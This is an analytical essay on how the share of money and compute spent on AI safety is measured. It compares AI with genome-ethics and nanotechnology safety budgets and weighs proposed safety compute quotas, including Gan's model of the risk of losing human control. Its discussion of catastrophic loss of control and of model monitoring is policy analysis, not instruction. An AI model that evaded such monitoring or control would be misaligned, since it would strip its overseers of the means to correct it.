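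The advocates have a good reason to use a narrow numerator. Twenty papers on offensive language do little to show whether people could control a system more intelligent than they are. But the same reasoning applies to the denominator. Aschenbrenner excluded most safety researchers because their work didn't address the central problem, but he counted all 100,000 machine learning researchers, most of whom were doing nothing to bring such a system closer. A consistent ratio would compare the people working on the hardest alignment problems with the people inventing and running the training methods behind the strongest models. Nobody has published a careful count of the second group.

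A reader of Aschenbrenner's essay raised another objection. The reader doubted that alignment was solvable at all, and worried that a growing alignment field could reassure companies and the public without making AI any safer. On that view, a better ratio might be a bad sign. Aschenbrenner saw the imbalance as an opportunity, because the huge machine learning community could supply excellent researchers. This has since happened to some extent, with researchers outside the established safety organisations accounting for about 85% of the growth in yearly safety papers at the main conferences.

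### A checklist for new ratios

Olson offered a newer version in March 2026, writing in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A large airliner holds roughly 300 to 400 passengers, so the 90 technical safety staff on McAleese's list for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined would fit easily. The whole field, with about 1,100 people in 2025, would need three or four planes. Olson was writing about AI companies' staff, but a reader who saw only the plane comparison could easily apply it to the whole field.

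These checks will catch most of the problems in such claims:

1. Find the first statement of the ratio and its date. If its author gave no source, treat it as an illustration.
2. Identify the unit. A ratio of people can't confirm or update a ratio of dollars.
3. Write down who or what is in each count, and apply the same test of relevance to both. If only work on catastrophe counts as safety, only work on the most powerful systems should count as capabilities.
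4. Check that both counts cover the same year and the same countries, and look for distortions such as online conferences or very large single investments.
5. Work backwards. Divide a known total for AI by the ratio, and see whether the implied number of safety researchers or dollars is believable.
6. Recalculate with a wider and a narrower definition of safety. If the answer changes tenfold, quote the range.
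7. Don't infer a trend from one ratio, or a shortage from its size alone.

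## Comparing AI with safety and ethics spending in other technology programmes

The share of AI spending that goes to safety and ethics is easier to judge next to the same share for other technologies. Two American government programmes have published such figures for many years. The Human Genome Project reserved 3–5% of its budget for research on ethical, legal and social questions, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative has reported spending roughly 2–7% of its budget on research into safety and responsible development.

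Donations to AI safety come to about 0.15% of private investment in AI. This is far below both shares, but much of the gap comes from how people calculate them. Calculating nanotechnology's share more like AI's gives only about 0.5%.

### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003. Many people feared that employers and insurers would discriminate against anyone with a genetic risk of disease. Earlier eugenics movements had used ideas about heredity to justify forced sterilisation.

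Little planning went into the percentage. According to *Self Critical Federal Science*, James Watson, the project's first director at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), set aside 3–5% of the budget on his own authority while answering a reporter's question at a press conference in 1988. Jean McEwen, who later directed the resulting programme, said it began "almost as an afterthought" (National Human Genome Research Institute [NHGRI], 2014).

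*Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) describes how the figure became law. NIH started at 3% and reached 5% in 1991. The Department of Energy, which ran the other part of the project, settled on 3% after Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials at a hearing for reserving nothing. In 1993 Congress required the NIH genome centre to spend "not less than 5 percent".

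NIH spent $1.57 million on this research in 1990 and about $22 million in 2020. The set-aside came to $23.53 million in 2023, according to ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024). The 5% minimum now applies only to the institute's budget for outside researchers, so the share of its whole budget is smaller. Between 2018 and 2021 the share stayed between 5.1% and 5.4%, which suggests the legal minimum has also been an approximate maximum.

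By September 1991 NIH had funded 25 research grants and ten national conferences. Dolan and colleagues credit the wider body of research with helping to produce the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, better consent forms for genetic studies, and rules for sharing genetic data. The research also informed a government report that became evidence in the Supreme Court case against Myriad Genetics, which held patents on human genes. Such influence is hard to prove, and at least one of the three researchers belongs to a centre the programme funds.

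Some genome scientists thought the programme's study of consequences was a poor use of project money. Some bioethicists feared that its grants would draw scholars away from other medical problems and make them reluctant to criticise the project that paid them. Watson said of the programme, "It kept us from being attacked", according to *Grand Challenges in Global Health*.

The argument about independence reached its peak in 1996, when Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed a planned book on the genetics of behaviour. Lori Andrews, the law professor who chaired the programme's working group, resigned over what she saw as interference. The other members left after an outside review, and by 1997 the group no longer provided policy advice. Troy Duster, a sociologist who briefly replaced Andrews, also thought it absurd to spend 95% on science and 5% on its social consequences, and raised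 the idea of an equal split.

Dolan and colleagues suggest that Collins may have wanted to end a group whose agenda didn't match NIH's, or that the review may simply have moved the group's policy work to other committees. Either way, the share of the budget stayed at about 5%, so the percentage alone doesn't show the most important change in the programme's history.

### The National Nanotechnology Initiative

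Nanotechnology uses materials between about 1 and 100 nanometres in size, which can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance. Some particles are small enough to enter cells and may be able to reach the brain. American agencies therefore pay for research on whether these materials harm people or the environment. The National Nanotechnology Initiative has coordinated the agencies' work since 2001. It has no money of its own, so its "budget" is the sum of what the agencies report.

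| Year | Category | Spending ($ million) | Whole budget ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Environmental, health and safety research | 37.7 | about 1,300 | 3% |
| 2010 | Environmental, health and safety research | 90 | about 1,900 | 5% |
| 2015 | Environmental, health and safety research | 98.9 | about 1,500 | 7% |
| 2016, requested | Environmental, health and safety research | 105.4 | about 1,500 | 7% |
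| 2024 | Responsible development | 53.9 | 2,248.3 | 2.4% |
| 2025, estimated | Responsible development | 49.1 | 2,122.4 | 2.3% |
| 2026, proposed | Responsible development | 15.5 | 1,449.1 | 1.1% |

The 2006 figures come from *Nanotechnology* (2008), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, and the 2010 figures come from the office's later audit, *Nanotechnology* (2012). The 2015 and 2016 figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, and the rest come from the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026).

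Safety's share of the nanotechnology budget rose from 2006 to 2010 because safety research more than doubled while the whole budget grew by almost half. The share rose again from 2010 to 2015, mainly because the whole budget shrank by about a fifth, while safety research grew by only 10%. If the budget had stayed at $1.9 billion, safety's share in 2015 would have been 5.2%, so about three-quarters of the second increase came from cuts to other nanotechnology research. AI's funding ratio rose for a similar reason when private investment fell in 2022 and 2023.

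The figures for 2024 onwards belong to a different series, so comparing them with earlier figures can't show how much safety research declined. The drop from 7% to 2.4% is surprising because "responsible development", a goal in the initiative's earlier plans, included safety research along with other work. However, agencies may have moved projects between categories, and the total now includes NASA work that earlier reports left out.

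In the newer series, the proposal for 2026 would cut the whole budget by 32% and responsible development by 68%. It includes no nanotechnology money for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which studies dangers to workers and had an estimated $8 million for nanotechnology in 2025. These figures reflect the president's priorities, and Congress decides the actual budget.

### The dispute over what agencies counted

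The official figures drew objections almost as soon as agencies began to publish them. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a research group at the Woodrow Wilson Center in Washington, found only $11 million of "highly relevant" risk research in 2005, or about $30 million on a wider count, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts, which helped launch the project. Physics Today's *Nanotech risk research needs strategy, money* reported that Clayton Teague, who directed the initiative's coordinating office, put the 2005 figure at $35 million and expected $38 million in 2006.

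The group's chief science adviser, Andrew Maynard, took the dispute to Congress. The government had listed 246 projects that it said accounted for $68 million of safety research in 2006. Maynard (2008), in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008*, testified that only 62 of them were highly relevant. He accepted that every project had some bearing on safety, but complained that nobody could check the total because the government had published neither the cost of each project nor its relevance.

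GAO's auditors reached a less severe conclusion. They read the descriptions of 119 projects behind the official $37.7 million and rejected 22, worth about $7 million. Many of those projects used nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazards. Counting security tools that merely use AI as AI safety work is the same mistake.

The next table shows how these decisions change the share for a single year.

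| What counts as safety research in 2006 | Spending ($ million) | Share of $1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Highly relevant projects on the government's list | 13 | 1.0% |
| Highly relevant projects, including some missing from the list | 20 | 1.6% |
| Highly or substantially relevant projects on the list | 29 | 2.2% |
| The official total without the projects GAO rejected | about 31 | 2.4% |
| The official total | 37.7 | 2.9% |
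| Everything on the government's list | 68 | 5.2% |

A National Research Council committee gave another estimate for 2006, 3.7%, according to EHS Today's *Official*. The estimates therefore differ about fivefold, although they all cover the same government's spending in the same year.

Missing projects also distorted a comparison between Europe and the United States. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Europe Spends Nearly Twice as Much as U.S. on Nanotech Risk Research* reported spending of $24 million in Europe and $13 million in the United States. Including the American projects missing from the US government's list raises the US figure to $20 million and reduces Europe's lead to less than a fifth. The European list may also have had gaps.

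GAO also found that some relevant research was left out. NIH didn't report research on using tiny particles to deliver drugs, because safety wasn't its main purpose, even though the work would show how such particles behave in the body. Agencies also counted projects differently. The National Science Foundation reported projects with any relevance to safety. The workplace safety institute reported all its nanotechnology research, on the grounds that its whole mission was safety. NIH put each project into a single category, while some other agencies divided a project's cost among several.

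In 2008 GAO recommended clearer guidance, but four years later the agencies still had none. In the later audit, GAO doubted that 43 of 236 projects, worth $15.5 million out of $91.4 million, belonged in the safety total. Without the doubtful projects, safety's share was about 2.4% in 2006 and 4.0% in 2010, compared with official figures of 2.9% and 4.7%. The share still rose because the auditors rejected a similar fraction of the money in both years, so the trend was more reliable than the level, as it was for AI.

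Maynard wanted Congress to reserve at least 10% of the nanotechnology budget for risk research. He had estimated that the most urgent questions would cost $50 million a year to study and thought the rest of the reserved money should pay for more exploratory work. A draft House bill included the 10% minimum, which would have come to about $150 million a year. Congress did not pass that bill or the later bills to renew the initiative's founding law, and safety research did not reach 10% of the budget in any of the years above.

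### Drugs, reactors and aircraft

Drug development, nuclear power and aviation are better known for taking safety seriously, but they are harder to use as benchmarks. Much of their safety work is part of designing, testing and licensing the product, so companies have no reason to record it separately.

A trial of a new blood pressure drug tests whether the drug works and whether it harms patients, and the same doctors examine the same people for both purposes. When GAO's auditors asked about nanotechnology projects, the health department told them that American law requires regulators to weigh a drug's safety and effectiveness together. For some of the drugs in these projects, the auditors couldn't tell how much of the research concerned safety. An accountant could reasonably assign all of a trial's cost to safety, half of it, or only the extra cost of the safety tests.

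Nuclear power has the same problem on a larger scale. In a hypothetical example, a reactor costs $10 billion, including $3 billion for its containment building, backup cooling and inspections, and the owner also pays $50 million for a separate safety research programme. Safety spending equals 0.5% of the reactor's cost if only the research counts and 30.5% if the equipment and inspections count too. The lower figure would make the nuclear industry look careless about safety, even though the owner can't run the reactor without satisfying a regulator.

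An aircraft maker must likewise show that a new airliner is safe before it can carry passengers. Engineers who test a wing learn how much load it can bear, which affects safety, and how much weight they can remove, which affects fuel costs. A budget line called "safety research" would leave out most of this work.

Counts of safety grants or papers already leave out some of the resources AI companies use for safety, such as the compute that runs OpenAI's monitoring system. If governments begin to license AI models, these counts will probably leave out more of what companies do for safety.

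### Shares with a known definition and payer

Several European programmes adopted the American approach to genome research or something close to it. The Dutch government reserved 4% of a €189 million genomics programme in 2001, or about €7.6 million. Its genomics initiative later raised the share to 5%. Norwegian programmes in biotechnology and nanotechnology have reserved between 2% and 5%. All these figures come from Dolan and colleagues and show what funders allocated rather than what researchers spent.

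| Programme | What counts | Payer | Year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project | Ethical, legal and social research | NIH | 1990 | 3% |
| Human Genome Project | Ethical, legal and social research | NIH | From 1991 | 5% |
| Human Genome Project | Ethical, legal and social research | US Department of Energy | From 1990 | 3% |
| US genome institute | Ethical, legal and social research | NIH | 2021 | 5.3% of research grants |
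| Dutch genomics programme | Ethical, legal, social, economic and psychological research | Dutch government | 2001 | 4% |
| Netherlands Genomics Initiative | Research on genomics and society | Dutch government | 2004 | 5% |
| Norwegian biotechnology and nanotechnology programmes | Ethical, legal and social research | Research Council of Norway | From 2014 | 2–5% |
| National Nanotechnology Initiative | Environmental, health and safety research | US agencies | 2006 to 2015 | 3–7% |
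| National Nanotechnology Initiative | Responsible development | US agencies | 2024 | 2.4% |

The table includes only programmes that published a share, and most of them did so because someone had reserved the money in advance. It therefore doesn't show that a responsible technology programme typically spends about 5% on safety or ethics. Dolan and colleagues describe the American commitment to genome ethics as unique among the country's biosciences. A typical research programme of the time would have had no budget line for ethics.

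### Public programmes and private investment

Each share in the table compares a funder's spending on safety or ethics with the same funder's spending on research. The 0.15% for AI instead compares donors' spending on safety with investors' spending on AI.

This matters a lot for nanotechnology because companies also spend heavily on it. The consulting firm Lux Research estimated worldwide public and private funding for nanotechnology at $18.5 billion in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service. American agencies spent $90 million on safety research in 2010 and about $102 million in 2014, so they probably spent around $100 million in 2012. That was about 0.5% of the worldwide total, roughly a tenth of the official share.

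The 0.5% leaves out safety research by companies and other governments, but AI's 0.15% has similar omissions. The first figure is more than three times the second, but this doesn't prove that the AI field neglects safety, because some private AI investment goes to things other than research.

Anthropic estimated that safety took 6% of its research compute in one week of July 2026. This figure is more comparable to the official nanotechnology shares because it measures safety research against all research at a single organisation, though in compute rather than dollars. Anthropic decided for itself what to count, as the nanotechnology agencies did. GAO's auditors later rejected about a sixth of the agencies' 2010 total.

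The fairest comparison would use a government's own AI research budget. For example, an analyst could divide the $20 million that the US National Science Foundation announced for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024 by its total spending on AI research in those years. The resulting share would be comparable with the others in the table, provided that the analyst also checked for safety projects funded under other headings.

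### Social research and technical research

The genome project's 5% is a poor benchmark for AI alignment spending, because it paid for research on privacy, discrimination, genetic counselling and the meaning of disease. The researchers didn't try to make DNA sequencing more controllable. They didn't need to, because a DNA sequence can't act by itself and the danger came from what people might do with the information.

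The closest AI equivalent is research on fairness, privacy and regulation. The share of papers that Silva classed as ethics stayed between 5% and 7% at ten conferences. Its similarity to the genome figure means little, because the genome figure is a share of spending rather than papers. Many AI ethics papers also propose technical methods that genome ethicists would have had no reason to develop.

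Nanotechnology is a better comparison for technical safety. Toxicologists who expose cells to a new particle do similar work to researchers who test an AI model for dangerous abilities. The comparison is weaker for work that changes how a system behaves. Designing a less toxic particle may be budgeted as materials research, while training an AI model to be less deceptive usually counts as safety research.

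In 2006, agencies also spent $35.7 million on education and on ethical, legal and other social research in nanotechnology, almost as much as on safety. Adding the two raises nanotechnology's share from 2.9% to 5.6%. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Budget* put the totals since 2005, including requests for 2012, at nearly $650 million for safety research and more than $350 million for education and social research. The combined share isn't directly comparable with Responsible AI because it includes school materials and technical training.

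### Set-asides and voluntary giving

A set-aside grows automatically with the programme it belongs to. Spending on genome ethics rose 14-fold between 1990 and 2020 because NIH's genome budget grew and the rate went from 3% to 5%. It would have risen even if concern about genetic discrimination had disappeared, and a steady 5% shows only that officials followed the rule. AI donors, by contrast, decide each year how much to give, so a change in AI's ratio can reflect a change in their concern.

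The genome institute's legal minimum also protects the share when budgets fall. It would rule out a cut like the one proposed for nanotechnology in 2026, which would reduce funding for responsible development twice as steeply as the whole budget. It does not protect against a cut to all of the institute's grants.

Set-asides and donations also differ in who controls the research. The dispute between Andrews and Collins arose because the genome project paid for the study of its own effects. Safety teams inside AI companies are in much the same position, while groups funded by outside donors have more freedom to criticise the companies. That freedom may shrink if the owners of AI companies become the main donors. The genome project is a useful precedent for AI here because the conflict of interest doesn't depend on whether the share of the budget set aside is 1% or 10%.

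The percentages are a weak guide to how much safety and ethics spending AI needs. Watson chose his figure at a press conference, and the later programmes mostly used similar ones. Only Maynard started from a list of questions that researchers had to answer, and he worked out a sum of money before a percentage.

The comparison can also reverse depending on whether it uses dollars or percentages. Donors gave about $500 million to AI safety in 2025, roughly 21 times the genome ethics budget for 2023 and five times what American agencies spent on nanotechnology safety in 2015, before adjusting for inflation. But 5% of private AI investment in 2025 would have been $17 billion, about 34 times what donors gave. Anyone arguing from precedent has to explain why the need for safety research should grow with investment in the technology, and neither programme's budget is evidence on that question.

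## Assessing proposals for how large the safety share should be

Researchers have proposed minimum shares for AI safety that range from 5% of a company's compute to a third of its research budget. Their figures are round numbers or based on analogies, and none comes from an estimate of how much safety work AI needs. The case for any fixed share also depends on whether safety research has to grow as fast as capabilities research, and any answer to that is still an assumption.

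### The proposed shares

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They argued that companies can improve capabilities by training bigger models with more compute, but that this won't solve the safety problems, some of which may need breakthroughs. They also thought more research could make progress because few people had worked on many of these problems. These are good reasons to spend more on safety, but they don't show why the minimum should be a third. The paper called the amount "comparable" to funding for capabilities, but capabilities would get twice as much as safety if they received the other two-thirds.

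The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes minimum shares of compute to slow AI development. Once AI can fully automate software engineering, each frontier company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. At most 5% would remain for capabilities research. These percentages are examples. The safety minimum would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies effectively spent it all on capabilities. Regulators would raise it once the safety research seemed to be improving safety without advancing capabilities too much.

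*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a forum post by ptd (2026), ties the share to a capability level. Companies would give safety 25% of their compute by the time a model scores 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and more after that. GPT-6 Astra scored 169. ptd attributes 20–30% of a nuclear plant's capital costs to safety, and the 25% is the midpoint of that range. The plant's safety costs include equipment, so the analogy supports a share for safeguards and monitoring better than a share for research.

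The next table converts these shares to a common basis. It assumes that research budgets are divided the same way as research compute and, except in the third row, that research of all kinds takes 55% of a company's compute, as in Gan's earlier scenario.

| Proposal | Stated share | Share of research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | At least a third of research budgets | 33% |
| AI Futures Project, first stage | About 5% of all compute | 9% |
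| AI Futures Project, full proposal | 25% of all compute, with 70% for customers | 83% |
| ptd | 25% of all compute | 45% |

Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of research compute during one week in July 2026, less than every share in the table. The two proposals for 25% differ greatly because only the AI Futures Project would also cut capabilities research to 5%.

California may write minimum safety shares into law. State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, SB 27, on 7 December 2026. Its stated aim is that safety ["keeps pace with innovation"]. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the bill would set minimums for spending on safety and security and cap the proportion of compute companies use for AI research and development. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), it targets the five fastest-moving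 companies, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter.

The bill would also make companies publish monthly, independently verified reports on how they divide compute among risk mitigation, research and customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Even if lawmakers dropped the caps, those reports would replace much of the guesswork in current estimates of companies' safety shares.

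Company commitments are less specific about the safety share. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its compute is the best-known exception. Six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that commits them to monitor their models and accept independent audits, but it sets no amount of compute for safety research.

### Gan's model of who gives up the compute

A minimum share for safety has to take compute from something else. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether it should come from customers or from capabilities research. The company starts with the shares from Gan's earlier scenario (50% capabilities research, 5% safety research and 45% customers), and the model then works as follows:

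1. Capabilities research takes AI from full automation of coding to a system that outperforms top experts at nearly all intellectual work. At full speed this takes 18 months. The pace rises with the square root of the compute used, and total compute keeps growing, so halving the research share delays the finish by only 4.1 months.
2. Safety research builds knowledge that lowers the risk of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI. Learning has diminishing returns, so almost tripling safety's share, from 5% to 14.8%, makes it only about 36% faster.
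3. Half of the risk at full speed comes from time spent with systems at each capability level, and half from each gain in capability.
4. A regulator divides the compute to minimise total risk. Customers can lose at most 11.5% of the value they would have received over the 18 months, and no milestone can arrive more than 12 months late.

The model multiplies every later risk by e^(−S), where S is the stock of safety knowledge. The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the monthly risks, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75% probability corresponds to H = 1.39.

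Taking compute for safety from capabilities research delays new capabilities, while taking it from customers does not. The delay gives safety researchers more time to prepare for each new capability, but also prolongs people's exposure to existing systems. At the allocation Gan examined, moving one percentage point of compute to safety from capabilities research reduces the hazard by 25% more than moving it from customers.

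But the delay also hurts customers, who wait longer for the finished system and for the compute that becomes available when capabilities research is done. How much they lose depends on how much of that compute they could use.

| Source of extra safety compute | Cost to customers (index units) | Hazard reduction per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 39.3 | 0.084 |
| Capabilities research, if customers can use all the freed compute | 66.1 | 0.062 |
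| Capabilities research, if customers can use none of it | 37.1 | 0.111 |

The two sources are equally good if customers would get 63.5% of the company's compute after the finish. If customers would get more than that, they are the better source, because finishing early is valuable to them. Below that share, capabilities research is better.

If the compute for safety is taken from customers, a constant safety share of 14.8% lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. The probability falls to 51% if the company instead puts more than a third of its compute into safety at the start and returns to 5% halfway through the development of the new capabilities. Starting high works better because early knowledge protects against all the later risk, and because customers lose less while compute is scarce and models are weaker. A constant minimum share would therefore give up almost seven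 percentage points of the possible reduction.

The fall from 75% to 51% follows from the model's assumptions and is not a forecast. As in the earlier model, Gan took the 75% from an AI Futures Project example and fitted the productivity of safety research to the same example. With a starting figure of 25%, the same method gives 14%. The model's real result is that the hazard falls by about half in both cases, and this depends on how productive Gan assumed safety research to be. The model also assumes that the danger ends when the system is finished. In one variant where the danger continues, a constant rule with the same limit on customers' losses leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99%.

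Where extra safety compute should come from also depends on how much compute capabilities research uses. If it uses more than 64%, taking compute from it sacrifices less than taking it from customers, however much customers could use. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, and Gan concludes that on those figures extra safety compute should come from slowing capabilities research. But the 73% includes free users, internal use and safety research, so the share for capabilities research could be below 64%.

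### Relative and absolute effort

Gan's model can't show whether safety needs a fixed share, because it assumes that learning depends on safety's share of compute and not on the amount. In the model, safety researchers learn as much each month with 5% of a small company's compute as with 5% of the compute at a company a hundred times larger. If the amount mattered, safety researchers at a growing company would learn faster every month without any increase in their share.

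The main argument for watching the share is that faster capabilities research brings dangerous systems sooner, which leaves safety researchers less time to finish the same work. If the resources for capabilities research quadruple and its pace doubles, as in Gan's model, safety researchers have half as long and must work twice as fast. How much extra effort this takes depends on the returns to safety research.

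| How the speed of safety research responds to effort | Growth in safety effort needed | Ratio of safety to capabilities effort |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to effort | 2-fold | Halves |
| With the square root of effort | 4-fold | Stays the same |
| With the fourth root of effort | 16-fold | Quadruples |

A constant ratio is enough only if safety and capabilities research have the same returns to extra effort. If safety research is harder to speed up, perhaps because it depends on a few insights that adding people won't speed up, its share has to rise to keep pace. If extra safety researchers are unusually productive because the field is small, its share can shrink without safety research falling behind.

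This calculation assumes that a fixed amount of safety work has to be done. People who think absolute effort matters more point out that everyone can use a finding, whatever the size of the field.

But companies can use a finding only if its discoverers share it. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo says he wants developers to publish their training methods and alignment techniques, partly because this would speed up safety science. The finding also has to work on later models. Bengio and colleagues note that larger models are harder to interpret and that some kinds of unreliability persist or get worse as models grow.

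Other safety work can't be shared in this way. Every new model needs its own tests, and the cost of monitoring grows with use. The OpenAI monitoring system, for example, adds about 20% to the compute of whatever it covers. A fixed share makes more sense for testing and monitoring than for research into new methods, where the number of good researchers and their time probably matter more. None of the proposed research shares separates these two kinds of work.

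### Problems with a quota

A quota measures the resources a company puts into safety rather than the results the public cares about. Raising safety's share of research compute from 6% to a third would require more than five times as much safety compute, and a company might use up the increase on weak projects or needlessly large experiments. Under Gan's assumptions about diminishing returns, the increase would make learning only about 68% faster. Supporters can fairly reply that this is still a large gain if the danger is serious. A minimum can also become a maximum, as roughly happened with the genome programme's 5% set-aside.

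The AI Futures Project would eventually prefer to limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to stay below a ceiling, such as 1% a month. This would reward a company for using a safer design even if its safety team stayed the same size. Compute shares are a cruder measure, but they are much easier to check than these estimates. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that companies would pressure the assessors and that a hostile government could use such subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked.

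Safety research can also speed up capabilities. The AI Futures Project assumes that spending 25% of compute on safety would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% on capabilities research. Under its full proposal, that would double the effective capabilities share from 5% to 10%, still far below the 50% in Gan's scenario. The effect is a bigger problem for a safety minimum with no limit on capabilities research. If the company in Gan's scenario raised its safety share from 5% to 25% using only compute that had served customers, the same rate of spillover would raise its effective capabilities share from 51% to 55%.

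Spillover, where safety work also advances capabilities, makes it harder to choose a share in advance. Gan tested constant shares against 13 assumptions about how safety research works. In the main case, not knowing which assumption was true could leave the probability of catastrophe up to 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary. Learning whether safety work also advanced capabilities removed that loss, but learning whether safety research was unproductive did not reduce it.

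The most obvious way to defeat a quota is to relabel other work as safety. A company short of its 25% could count work on human feedback or product reliability, and an auditor would struggle to object because much of that work does also serve safety. To deter this, the AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the code and results from all compute that counts towards the minimum. A company that passed off capabilities research as safety would then pay for all of that research and share the benefits with its competitors.

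Companies would keep their most advanced code out of any experiment they had to publish, so the research might provide little information about their best models. The proposal therefore allows exceptions, such as for code that would reveal a model's architecture. Publication also wouldn't stop a company from meeting its quota with harmless, unimportant studies. Auditors would still have to judge quality, though they could get help from outside researchers who read the published work.

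Some proposals would avoid a permanent share. The Institute for Progress (IFP) suggests setting risk thresholds for automated AI research. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move resources from the risky work to safety research or to spreading existing AI more widely. This avoids imposing burdens before there is serious danger, but it works only if someone notices the danger in time.

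The proposals also differ on when safety needs the most resources. ptd would raise the share as models become more capable, and the AI Futures Project thinks extra time is most valuable late in development, when smarter AI systems can help with safety research. But Gan's best rule gives safety the most resources at the start, because Gan assumes that lessons from weak models apply fully to strong ones and that safety research never becomes more productive. Gan calculates that compute for safety could rise relative to compute for customers only if the productivity of safety research more than tripled over the period. Whether AI systems will improve safety research that much therefore matters more for setting a target than the difference between 25% and a third.
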